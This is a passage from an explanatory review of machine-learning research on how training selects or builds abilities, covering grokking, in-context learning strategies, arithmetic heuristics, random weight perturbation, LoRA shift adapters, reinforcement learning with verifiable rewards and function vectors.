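The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), where some answers in the training data were wrong, stronger weight decay clearly sped up grokking with the optimisers AdamW and Muon, but not with Adam. This may be because AdamW shrinks the weights directly, whereas the usual version of Adam rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) attributes most of the difference in grokking speed between transformers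 and MLPs to the optimiser and regularisation (penalties such as weight decay), not the architecture.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) splits the process after memorisation into two stages. Each neuron initially responds to a mixture of frequencies, or ways of arranging the numbers around a circle. In the first stage, the strongest frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the error on new sums drops sharply. In the second stage, weight decay slowly raises accuracy to 100%.

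Networks can stop generalising even when the training data stays the same. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that grokked and then, after very long training on the original dataset, lost their accuracy on new examples. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a similar collapse and finds that it depends on the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues' theory assumes that weight decay is present, so it doesn't predict a collapse in networks trained without it.

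### Learning from the prompt or recalling a task

The same choice arises when a model learns in context, working out a task from examples in its prompt. It can recall a similar task from training or use a method that also works on new tasks.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$, and each prompt gives up to 16 examples of an input $x$ with a target $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$. The training data contained $M$ different tasks. The best strategy for exactly those tasks is to average them, giving more weight to tasks that fit the prompt:

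$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best strategy for tasks in general is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates $w$ from the examples alone.

An eight-layer model switched strategies somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, training on more examples of each task brought the model closer to the memorising strategy, while above it, more examples brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of $w$ doubled (from 8 to 16 to 32), whereas the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length.

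Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as circuit efficiency would predict if memorising many tasks takes more weight. In a smaller model, adding width or layers raised the threshold, presumably because it left more room for memorising.

### Weighing fit against complexity

In grokking, a network memorises first and generalises later, but in-context learning often goes the other way. The model starts with the general strategy and abandons it after longer training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this reversal with a model of how strongly training favours each strategy. After $N$ training steps, the log-odds of memorising over generalising are

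$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising predicts the training tasks, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two strategies. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The transformer's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with weights set by $\eta$.

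Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general strategy. As $N$ grows, the better fit of memorising outweighs its complexity, and the model switches to memorising. More tasks delay this switch because they make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in fit, $\Delta L$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, halving $\Delta L$ would quadruple the time until the switch.

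Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using 11 training runs that varied the number of tasks. They tested the formula on linear regression, on labelling items and on guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. It explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on linear regression and did about as well on the urn task. Transformers with wider MLP blocks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more.

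The formula doesn't explain why memorising comes first in grokking. Memorising modular sums requires larger weights but is faster to learn, so learning speed doesn't always follow complexity. The two cases also end differently because of how well each strategy fits the training data. In modular addition, both circuits get every training answer right, so the weight penalty can decide which one wins, whereas in regression, memorising continues to fit the training tasks better.

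Wurgaft and colleagues also question whether the general strategy is ever permanent. In the urn task, even transformers trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues saw no drift above their threshold, even when they trained a small model four times longer. The two results can both be right if the switch takes long enough, and under the formula it can take almost unlimited time when the two strategies make nearly the same predictions.

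### Rival strategies that share parts

Competing strategies can also help each other form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers without MLP blocks to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters, followed by a third for the model to label. The third was always of the same kind as one of the first two, so the model could copy the label from the prompt. Each kind of character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the label.

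The model first learned to copy, using an induction circuit. It then gradually changed to a hybrid strategy, in which it stores each character's label but can output a label only if that label appears in the prompt. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The second-layer heads barely changed during the switch, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and started attending to the current token. The model still went through the same sequence of strategies when the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of it, but its strategy stopped changing when they froze the first layer.

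This sharing helps explain why a strategy that eventually loses appears at all. When researchers reshuffled the labels for every prompt, so that only copying worked, a new model made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a model that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. That layer might have kept traces of earlier copying, so they repeated the test with a model trained only on data suited to the hybrid. Its second layer still helped, but only when they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

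Copying also persisted when the researchers used the same image for the matching character and the one to label. Normally, the characters in a prompt came from different people's handwriting, which made them harder to match. Copying persisted in a 12-layer model too, but that comparison is less conclusive because copying had not fully faded there with the original data either.

### An algorithm and a shortcut for graphs

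*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where removing training examples leads to a more general solution. A graph is a set of nodes, some joined by edges. The task is to decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. The input is a matrix $A$ with a 1 along the diagonal and wherever two nodes share an edge. An entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $k$ steps apart, so a model can solve the task by computing a high enough power of $A$.

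Most of the theory concerns a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it. The starting matrix is $h=[I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With the simplest weights, and ignoring a constant, one attention layer computes

$$h h^\top h=(I+A^2)[I,A]=[I+A^2,\;A+A^3].$$

Each layer multiplies three copies of its input, which triples the distance the model can cover, so $L$ layers reach $3^L$ steps. Ye and colleagues proved that no choice of nonnegative weights can handle every graph with longer paths. Trained models had the same limit even though their weights could be negative. Two-layer models were over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 steps apart, but both were unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

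A standard two-layer model trained on random 20-node graphs got nearly all new random graphs completely right, but almost no graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in such a chain is 9 steps, which a two-layer model can handle, so training had not found the general solution.

The simplified model instead learned weights close to a mixture of two patterns, because the right answer doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. One pattern passes information only between neighbouring nodes and computes powers of $A$. The other counts each node's edges, regardless of where they lead. It predicts that two nodes with many edges are connected, which is usually true in random graphs. It fails on a graph made of two separate groups where every node shares an edge with all the others in its group.

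Graphs with very long paths strengthen this shortcut. If two nodes are 12 steps apart, a two-layer model can't find the path by computing powers, so only the shortcut can raise the score for that pair. Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut because it wrongly predicts paths between their separate parts. Under several simplifying assumptions, Ye and colleagues proved that training removes the shortcut completely when the penalty from disconnected graphs outweighs the reward from connected ones.

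They then trained a one-layer model only on graphs whose longest path was at most 3 steps. The algorithm's share of the weights, measured by their squared size, rose to nearly 100%. The limit had to match the longest path the model could handle. Models trained with a limit of 2 steps failed on longer chains, and those trained with a limit of 4 struggled to learn the algorithm, though including a few graphs with longer paths did no harm. The standard two-layer transformer also solved the separate chains once its training graphs had no paths longer than 9 steps.

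These experiments explain unusually well why a model learns an algorithm or a shortcut, but the remedy is hard to apply elsewhere. The researchers knew the correct algorithm and exactly which examples the model could not handle, and nobody has a comparable way to sort ordinary text.

### Shortcuts in pretrained models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a single algorithm. The study tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the 8B model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right. One of these neurons activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

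Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched a simple pattern. Removing all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Removing neurons for several patterns that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much further. These heuristics developed gradually during Pythia's training. They were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint tested, so there was no sign they had replaced a different method.

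The difference between heuristics and an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. If some neurons promote numbers from 150 to 159 and others promote numbers ending in 8, together they select 158. A complete set of such rules would be a general method for numbers in a fixed range. These models also treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes column-by-column subtraction difficult. Nikankin and colleagues note that models processing one digit at a time might work differently.

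*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which high-level rule best predicts a model's answers and how it responds to changed activations. Heuristics do well, but the researchers say that the results don't rule out exact computation and that a model could use both.

Shortcuts can also become part of a more general solution. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. Models trained for this task often rely on shared words, so they may decide that "The doctor advised the president" implies "The president advised the doctor". They searched the trained model 12 times for a subnetwork with half of its heads and MLP blocks. All 12 subnetworks came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples, but their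 accuracy on one type of misleading example ranged from 4% to 50%.

BERT seems to have built its general solution on top of the shortcut. The same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including smaller ones that couldn't handle misleading examples at all. If the two solutions were separate subnetworks, they should have had few heads in common. Four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences. They were already important before the model learned to generalise, and removing them from the finished model made it much worse on misleading examples. The number of parts needed for those examples also rose as the model learned to handle them, whereas other researchers have seen the number fall during grokking.

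### How far the toy results carry over

A model can memorise all its training data in most grokking experiments but not in language-model pretraining. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia-6.9B could store about 25 billion bits, or 0.08 bits for each of its 300 billion training tokens. Training therefore mostly selects among partial solutions, such as heuristics and algorithms. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Grokking's sudden improvement depends on having one group of inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and one group of efficient circuits that are learned slowly, with nothing in between.

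The task-diversity threshold is hard to apply to language because it is unclear what counts as one task in ordinary text, whereas Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stable. Performance on related benchmark questions improved only later, at different times for different groups of texts. But OLMoE saw most of its training text about once, so a low loss may already reflect general learning. They also grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time, which makes each group's improvement look sudden whatever its cause.

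Their measurements of the model's internal routing are more informative. After the loss on a set of texts levelled off, the model increasingly sent different texts through similar sequences of experts. This suggests that a large model can keep replacing text-specific processing with shared processing after its training loss has stopped changing.

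## What fine-tuning and prompts select

A pretrained model can often take on a new task after a little extra training, or with none if the prompt describes the task. According to the selection account, the training or prompt selects abilities that are already in the weights. This account fits most of the short question-answering, arithmetic and formatting tasks that researchers have tested. It fits long chains of reasoning less well, because reinforcement learning can extend those at least slightly beyond what the model could already do.

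Finding new circuits would count against selection, as would finding that the adapted model solves problems the original never solves, however many attempts it gets, or that it needs a new computation that varies with the input rather than just a fixed adjustment. A higher score alone is weak evidence either way, because a model can fail a test by giving the right answer in the wrong format.

### Random changes to trained weights

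If useful abilities are easy to bring out, random changes to the weights might sometimes do it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and measured how often the score on a task improved. They call this frequency the solution density:

$$\delta(m)=\Pr_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big].$$

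Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $s$ is the score, $m$ is the required improvement and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, which was 0.001 in this experiment.

The density increased with model size. On the GSM8K maths problems, none of 500 perturbed copies of the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) matched the original, compared with 64% for the largest (32 billion). On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the share rose from 8% to 60%. This may partly be because larger models tolerate noise better. If noise only flipped a few answers at random, about half of the copies would match or beat the original. But copies that beat the original by a clear margin also became more common, which noise tolerance explains less well.

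Gan and Isola also found that the copies were specialists. They ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including maths, programming, chemistry and ordering the sentences of a story. A copy's rank on one task did little to predict its rank on another, especially in larger models. However, random error in the scores would also make the rankings appear unrelated, which weakens the evidence for specialisation.

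RandOpt turns the search into a training method. It makes 5,000 perturbed copies of the model, scores each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each test question by vote. On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 10.0% to 58.4%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 32.6% with the same amount of training computation, although the GRPO model answered each question only once.

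The selection step adds very little information. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits, whereas a mask can carry almost one bit per weight. RandOpt therefore largely avoids the objection that the search itself builds the solution. On GSM8K, however, more than half of its gain came from formatting. Questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format accounted for 19.0 percentage points, and questions that the original model had answered incorrectly accounted for 12.3.

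A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why pretraining matters. They took a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, added noise to copies of its weights, and tested whether the copies could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the copies came close. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and some were nearly right. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already almost perfect before noise was added, and the noise could not improve it. Varied pretraining seems to produce weights for which small changes lead to varied behaviours. RandOpt also gave no improvement on a small GPT-2 model, and it scored near zero on language models with no pretraining.

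### Similar gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains but found that they don't require noise in all the weights. In the open language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they perturbed one matrix or other component of the first layer at a time. On Countdown, perturbing each one alone recovered at least 85% of the gain from perturbing the whole model.

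They then left every weight unchanged and added noise only to the logits:

$$\ell_i=\ell+\sigma\epsilon_i.$$

Each "copy" $i$ has its own random list $\epsilon_i$, with one number per token in the vocabulary, and uses it at every step of every answer. For example, one copy might always slightly favour "so" over "thus". The selection and voting steps stayed the same.

The table compares the methods' accuracy, in percent, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. All results are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 50 voters, except the unchanged-model baseline, which answers once. Voting alone means sampling 50 answers from the unchanged model.

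| Setting | Unchanged model | Noise in all weights | Noise in logits | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies, longer answers allowed | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| 5,000 copies, longer answers allowed | 63.3 | 80.7 | – | 77.7 |
| 5,000 copies, original settings | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |

The result for noise in all weights depends on the size of the search. With 1,000 copies, it trails noise in the logits by 6.6 points. With 5,000, it reaches 80.7%, two test questions short of what noise in the logits achieved with 1,000. The fairest comparison is under the original settings, where both methods searched 5,000 copies. There, Dufour and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two methods in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was better in three of the other six.

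Voting helps because a model's errors tend to vary more than its correct answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, with the rest split among many other answers, a vote among 50 samples would be right about 97% of the time. On Countdown, voting alone raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 66.6% to 92.0%, slightly above the 91.8% from noise in all weights. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting alone on this model and task, so their comparison probably understated the benefit of voting.

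Selection still matters for weaker models. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 24.9% with voting alone, 33.2% with noise in the weights, and 40.4% with noise in the logits. Selection can also favor a trivial strategy. On the chemistry task, all three Qwen2.5 models scored exactly 31.9% with both perturbation methods, the same score as always giving the most common answer.

The selected copies don't look much like experts either. On 200 new Countdown problems, a sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for random copies and 67.7% for the original model. The best copy gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones.

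Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and a more deliberate search might find strong individual experts there. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola saw the highest density at 32 billion. The reply is not evidence that the base model lacked the abilities, because with noise only in the logits, the original weights do all the computation inside the network. The reply therefore supports the selection account more strongly than the original experiment does, even though it weakens the explanation based on nearby experts.

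### LoRA and constant shifts

Fine-tuning normally changes weights deliberately. The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters in Tan and colleagues' storage experiments are a cheap way to do this. Each one adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices, to a frozen weight matrix $W$, so that the layer uses

$$W+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=BA.$$

If $W$ is 768 by 768 and the rank is 8, then $B$ is 768 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 768. The correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% as many as $W$ has.

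Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how much of this correction depends on the input. If $z(x)$ is the vector that the matrix receives for input $x$, and $\mu$ is its average over many inputs, LoRA adds

$$\Delta W z(x)=\Delta W\mu+\Delta W\big(z(x)-\mu\big).$$

The left-hand term of the sum is the same for every input, so it can only shift the model in a fixed direction. The other term varies with the input. If adaptation only selects an ability, the constant term should be enough.

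Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, mostly classification and question answering, keeping only the constant term preserved 85% of LoRA's gain in accuracy. Removing the constant term preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing it preserved 84% and 75%. The constant term is therefore usually enough, but in most cases it isn't necessary. The two terms seem to carry much of the same information.

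One of the supporting measurements is less informative than it seems. LoRA's overall change to the model's activations pointed in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the shared direction, but a LoRA with random weights scored 0.84. Inputs for one task probably produce similar activations to begin with, so almost any LoRA would push them in similar directions.

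For a more direct test, Gröger and colleagues trained the constant part by itself. They added one learned vector to the residual stream after each layer, the same for every input and position. This "shift adapter" reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it has about 43,000 trainable parameters, while LoRA has 9.2 million.

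Other tests covered behaviours that need more than a fixed style. For rules the model can already follow, such as returning the last word of the input, LoRA's constant term kept 92% of the gain. It kept 74% for two arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table. The selection account predicts this drop, since pretraining could not have taught those rules.

### Stored expertise or easy tasks

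A constant vector can store new information, so the shift adapter's success does not prove that the model already had the answers. The adapter learned the arbitrary rules as well as LoRA did. At 2 bits per parameter, its 43,000 numbers could hold 86,000 bits, while a cipher for 26 letters takes fewer than 130. However, the vector is the same for every letter, so the model still has to use its contents to produce a different answer for each one. A short rule learned this way combines new data with an existing procedure.

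Many of the 17 tasks may also be too easy to distinguish between the accounts. The unadapted models already averaged 62%, and a constant shift could raise that by correcting the answer format or a bias towards certain options. Gröger and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from such corrections, as Gan and Isola did for GSM8K. Training all the weights gave 71.8%, less than training the shift, so greater flexibility didn't improve results on these tasks.

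The best evidence that a shift can only draw on abilities already formed in pretraining comes from checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science and expert questions, adaptation did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until the model had seen 105 billion tokens.

An experiment with writing systems more clearly separates selecting a behaviour from building it. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a trained shift produced only 7 or 8 and LoRA's constant term alone produced none. By 105 billion tokens, the constant term alone produced 37 to 40 scripts and a trained shift produced 38 to 41. The same kind of fine-tuning therefore seems to have built the behaviour in the early checkpoint and mostly selected it in the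 later one.

Gröger and colleagues suggest that random weight changes work when they happen to push a model into a region where a behaviour appears. They measured how far they could scale or rotate a shift before the behaviour disappeared. Behaviours that tolerated larger changes were also easier to find by random search, with a correlation of 0.43. Even for the most tolerant quarter of behaviours, the search found an expert in only 17% of cases.

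### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama 7B and fine-tuned versions of it, including one trained on arithmetic, keep track of which object is in which box. The circuit that did this in the original model also did it in the fine-tuned ones. By patching activations from the fine-tuned models into the original, the researchers traced most of the fine-tuned models' improvement to better handling of the correct object's position. Fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism, as the selection account predicts.

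Jain and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with small models and artificial tasks. Fine-tuning usually left the earlier abilities intact and added a "wrapper", their term for a small change that affects when the model uses those abilities. An ability that seemed to have disappeared came back quickly with a little relevant training.

The models could already do these tasks to some extent. In 2025, Xu Wang and colleagues instead chose maths tasks on which fine-tuning made a large difference. The circuits kept most of the same components, but the connections between them changed considerably. This suggests that fine-tuning built some new mechanisms from existing components. However, the comparison needs a baseline, because repeated circuit searches on one unchanged model can also return different connections.

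### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Models learn to reason through long maths and programming problems largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If the original model could already sometimes produce those solutions, RLVR may only make them more common.

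Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that answers a problem correctly 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 with a low pass@1 therefore means the model can find the answer but rarely does.

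Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. With 32-billion-parameter models on one maths benchmark, the base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

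A common form of RLVR gives an obvious reason for such a limit. GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ for its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. With a success rate of 0.1% and groups of eight, more than 99% of groups would contribute nothing.

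The two pass@k curves cross less reliably than it first appeared. Base models often write longer or less disciplined answers, so a strict length limit cuts off more of their answers, which can create or hide a crossing. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) removed problems that overlapped with the training data and allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens on 1,060 new competition problems. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models still fell slightly behind their base models at large $k$, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

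A lower pass@256 can also hide new abilities, because it combines problems gained with problems lost. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that, after RLVR, the model could solve some that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts. Losses on other problems increasingly cancelled out these gains. When training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that once strategies have specialised, a gain in pass@1 must make some problem harder to solve. But the proof assumes that RLVR only changes how often a model uses each existing strategy, so it can't show whether training creates new ones.

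### Which choices reinforcement learning changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with RLVR. They let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

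The base model could carry out most of the reasoning once directed. Still, the average answer had about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 tokens chosen by the trained model, which needed the whole solution so far as input for each choice. When the base model's own top choice replaced random sampling at the same kind of position, accuracy was only 14.7%. Choosing the next step may be a substantial part of the ability.

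*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a clearer case of selection. RLVR fixed 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had got wrong when it always took its most likely token. With random sampling, the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These problems were relatively easy, with a single-attempt success rate of 23.5%. Much of the benefit of short training came from formatting, although 2,000 further steps added a modest gain in reasoning.

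### Combining old skills in new ways

Pretraining data for ordinary language models is too varied for researchers to know which skills the models learned from it. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial maths problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

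Reinforcement learning on problems in the original range improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, also improved pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42 percentage points. Problems in that range left room for improvement but were easy enough to produce some rewards. The model had seen the individual operations before, but not in such long combinations.

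Some exposure during pretraining was still necessary. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to the new setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it did at 1%, even though those examples had only two operations.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much exposure a model needs to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to chain three to five small algebra problems, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two as well as the individual skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with another experiment, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on isolated maths skills, limited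 gains on combinations, and accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

New information can raise the limit more easily. Yue and colleagues found that training on solutions from a stronger model expanded what a model could solve. Cai and colleagues wrote teacher solutions for about 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability, briefly trained the model on them, and then used reinforcement learning. They repeated this process three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied part of the solution, so this is not evidence that rewards alone would have been enough.

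These results suggest that reinforcement learning selects existing abilities on problems the base model sometimes solves, and builds a limited new ability to combine familiar steps into longer sequences. They do not establish an upper limit on what it can build, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters and longer training sometimes added more ability.

### How a prompt selects a task

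A prompt acts only through activations. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues independently found that a single vector can carry much of the information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Todd and colleagues called theirs a function vector.

A prompt can list pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", and end with a new word for the model to complete. Todd and colleagues averaged each attention head's output at the final position over many such prompts. They then inserted these averages, one at a time, into runs on prompts with scrambled answers and identified the heads that did most to restore the right answer. The sum of those heads' averages is called the function vector. In GPT-J, about ten heads were enough. With the vector added, the model often produced the opposite even when the prompt had no examples, such as "big:". Across several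 simple tasks, this method raised average accuracy from near zero to more than half.

Function vectors are good evidence for selection by prompt, because each one specifies a task without containing the answer to the particular question, so the later layers have to apply the task to the new word. Adding and subtracting function vectors only sometimes produced a combined task.

A prompt can also select several tasks at once. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt, so that the final question had several reasonable answers. Models divided their probability among these answers, roughly according to each task's share of the examples. A small transformer did this even when every prompt in its training contained only one task. This resembles the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, in which a model used a weighted average of known tasks.

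A model has to do more than select the right skills when a task requires them in a particular order. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that a model shown examples of simple and combined tasks also has to recognise that the final task is a combination and match each skill to the right step.

### Instructions, examples and fine-tuning

If instructions and examples select the same ability, the model should use overlapping circuits for both. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, who introduced Edge Pruning in 2024, tested this in CodeLlama-13B with Boolean expressions such as "not True or False". They found one circuit for prompts that described the task and another for prompts that gave examples. Each contained less than 0.04% of the model's connections, yet the two overlapped substantially.

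Both circuits had to evaluate the same kind of expression, so they may overlap mainly in the parts that do the evaluation. The overlap is weaker evidence that the model uses the same mechanism to identify the task from the prompt. Edge Pruning also learns which connections to keep, so the mask-search objection applies here too.

Prompting and fine-tuning seem to differ more in how they change a model's behaviour. Gröger and colleagues split the effect of examples in a prompt into constant and input-specific parts, as they had for LoRA. The constant part preserved less of the gain than LoRA's did, and the two constant parts pointed in almost unrelated directions. Extracted vectors were also poor substitutes for training. One of three extraction methods used prompt examples, as Hendel and colleagues had. On nine behaviours, the best of the three scored 0.17 on a scale where 1 is full adherence,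 while a trained shift scored 0.68.

One likely reason is that examples provide data as well as identify the task. If a prompt shows a made-up cipher, an induction circuit can copy the answer from the matching example. The copied answer depends on the letter, so no constant vector could fully replace the circuit. A model fine-tuned with LoRA has no examples to look up when it answers, so it must store the cipher in its weights. For a familiar task such as giving opposites, the model only needs to identify the task, which may be why a single function vector works there.
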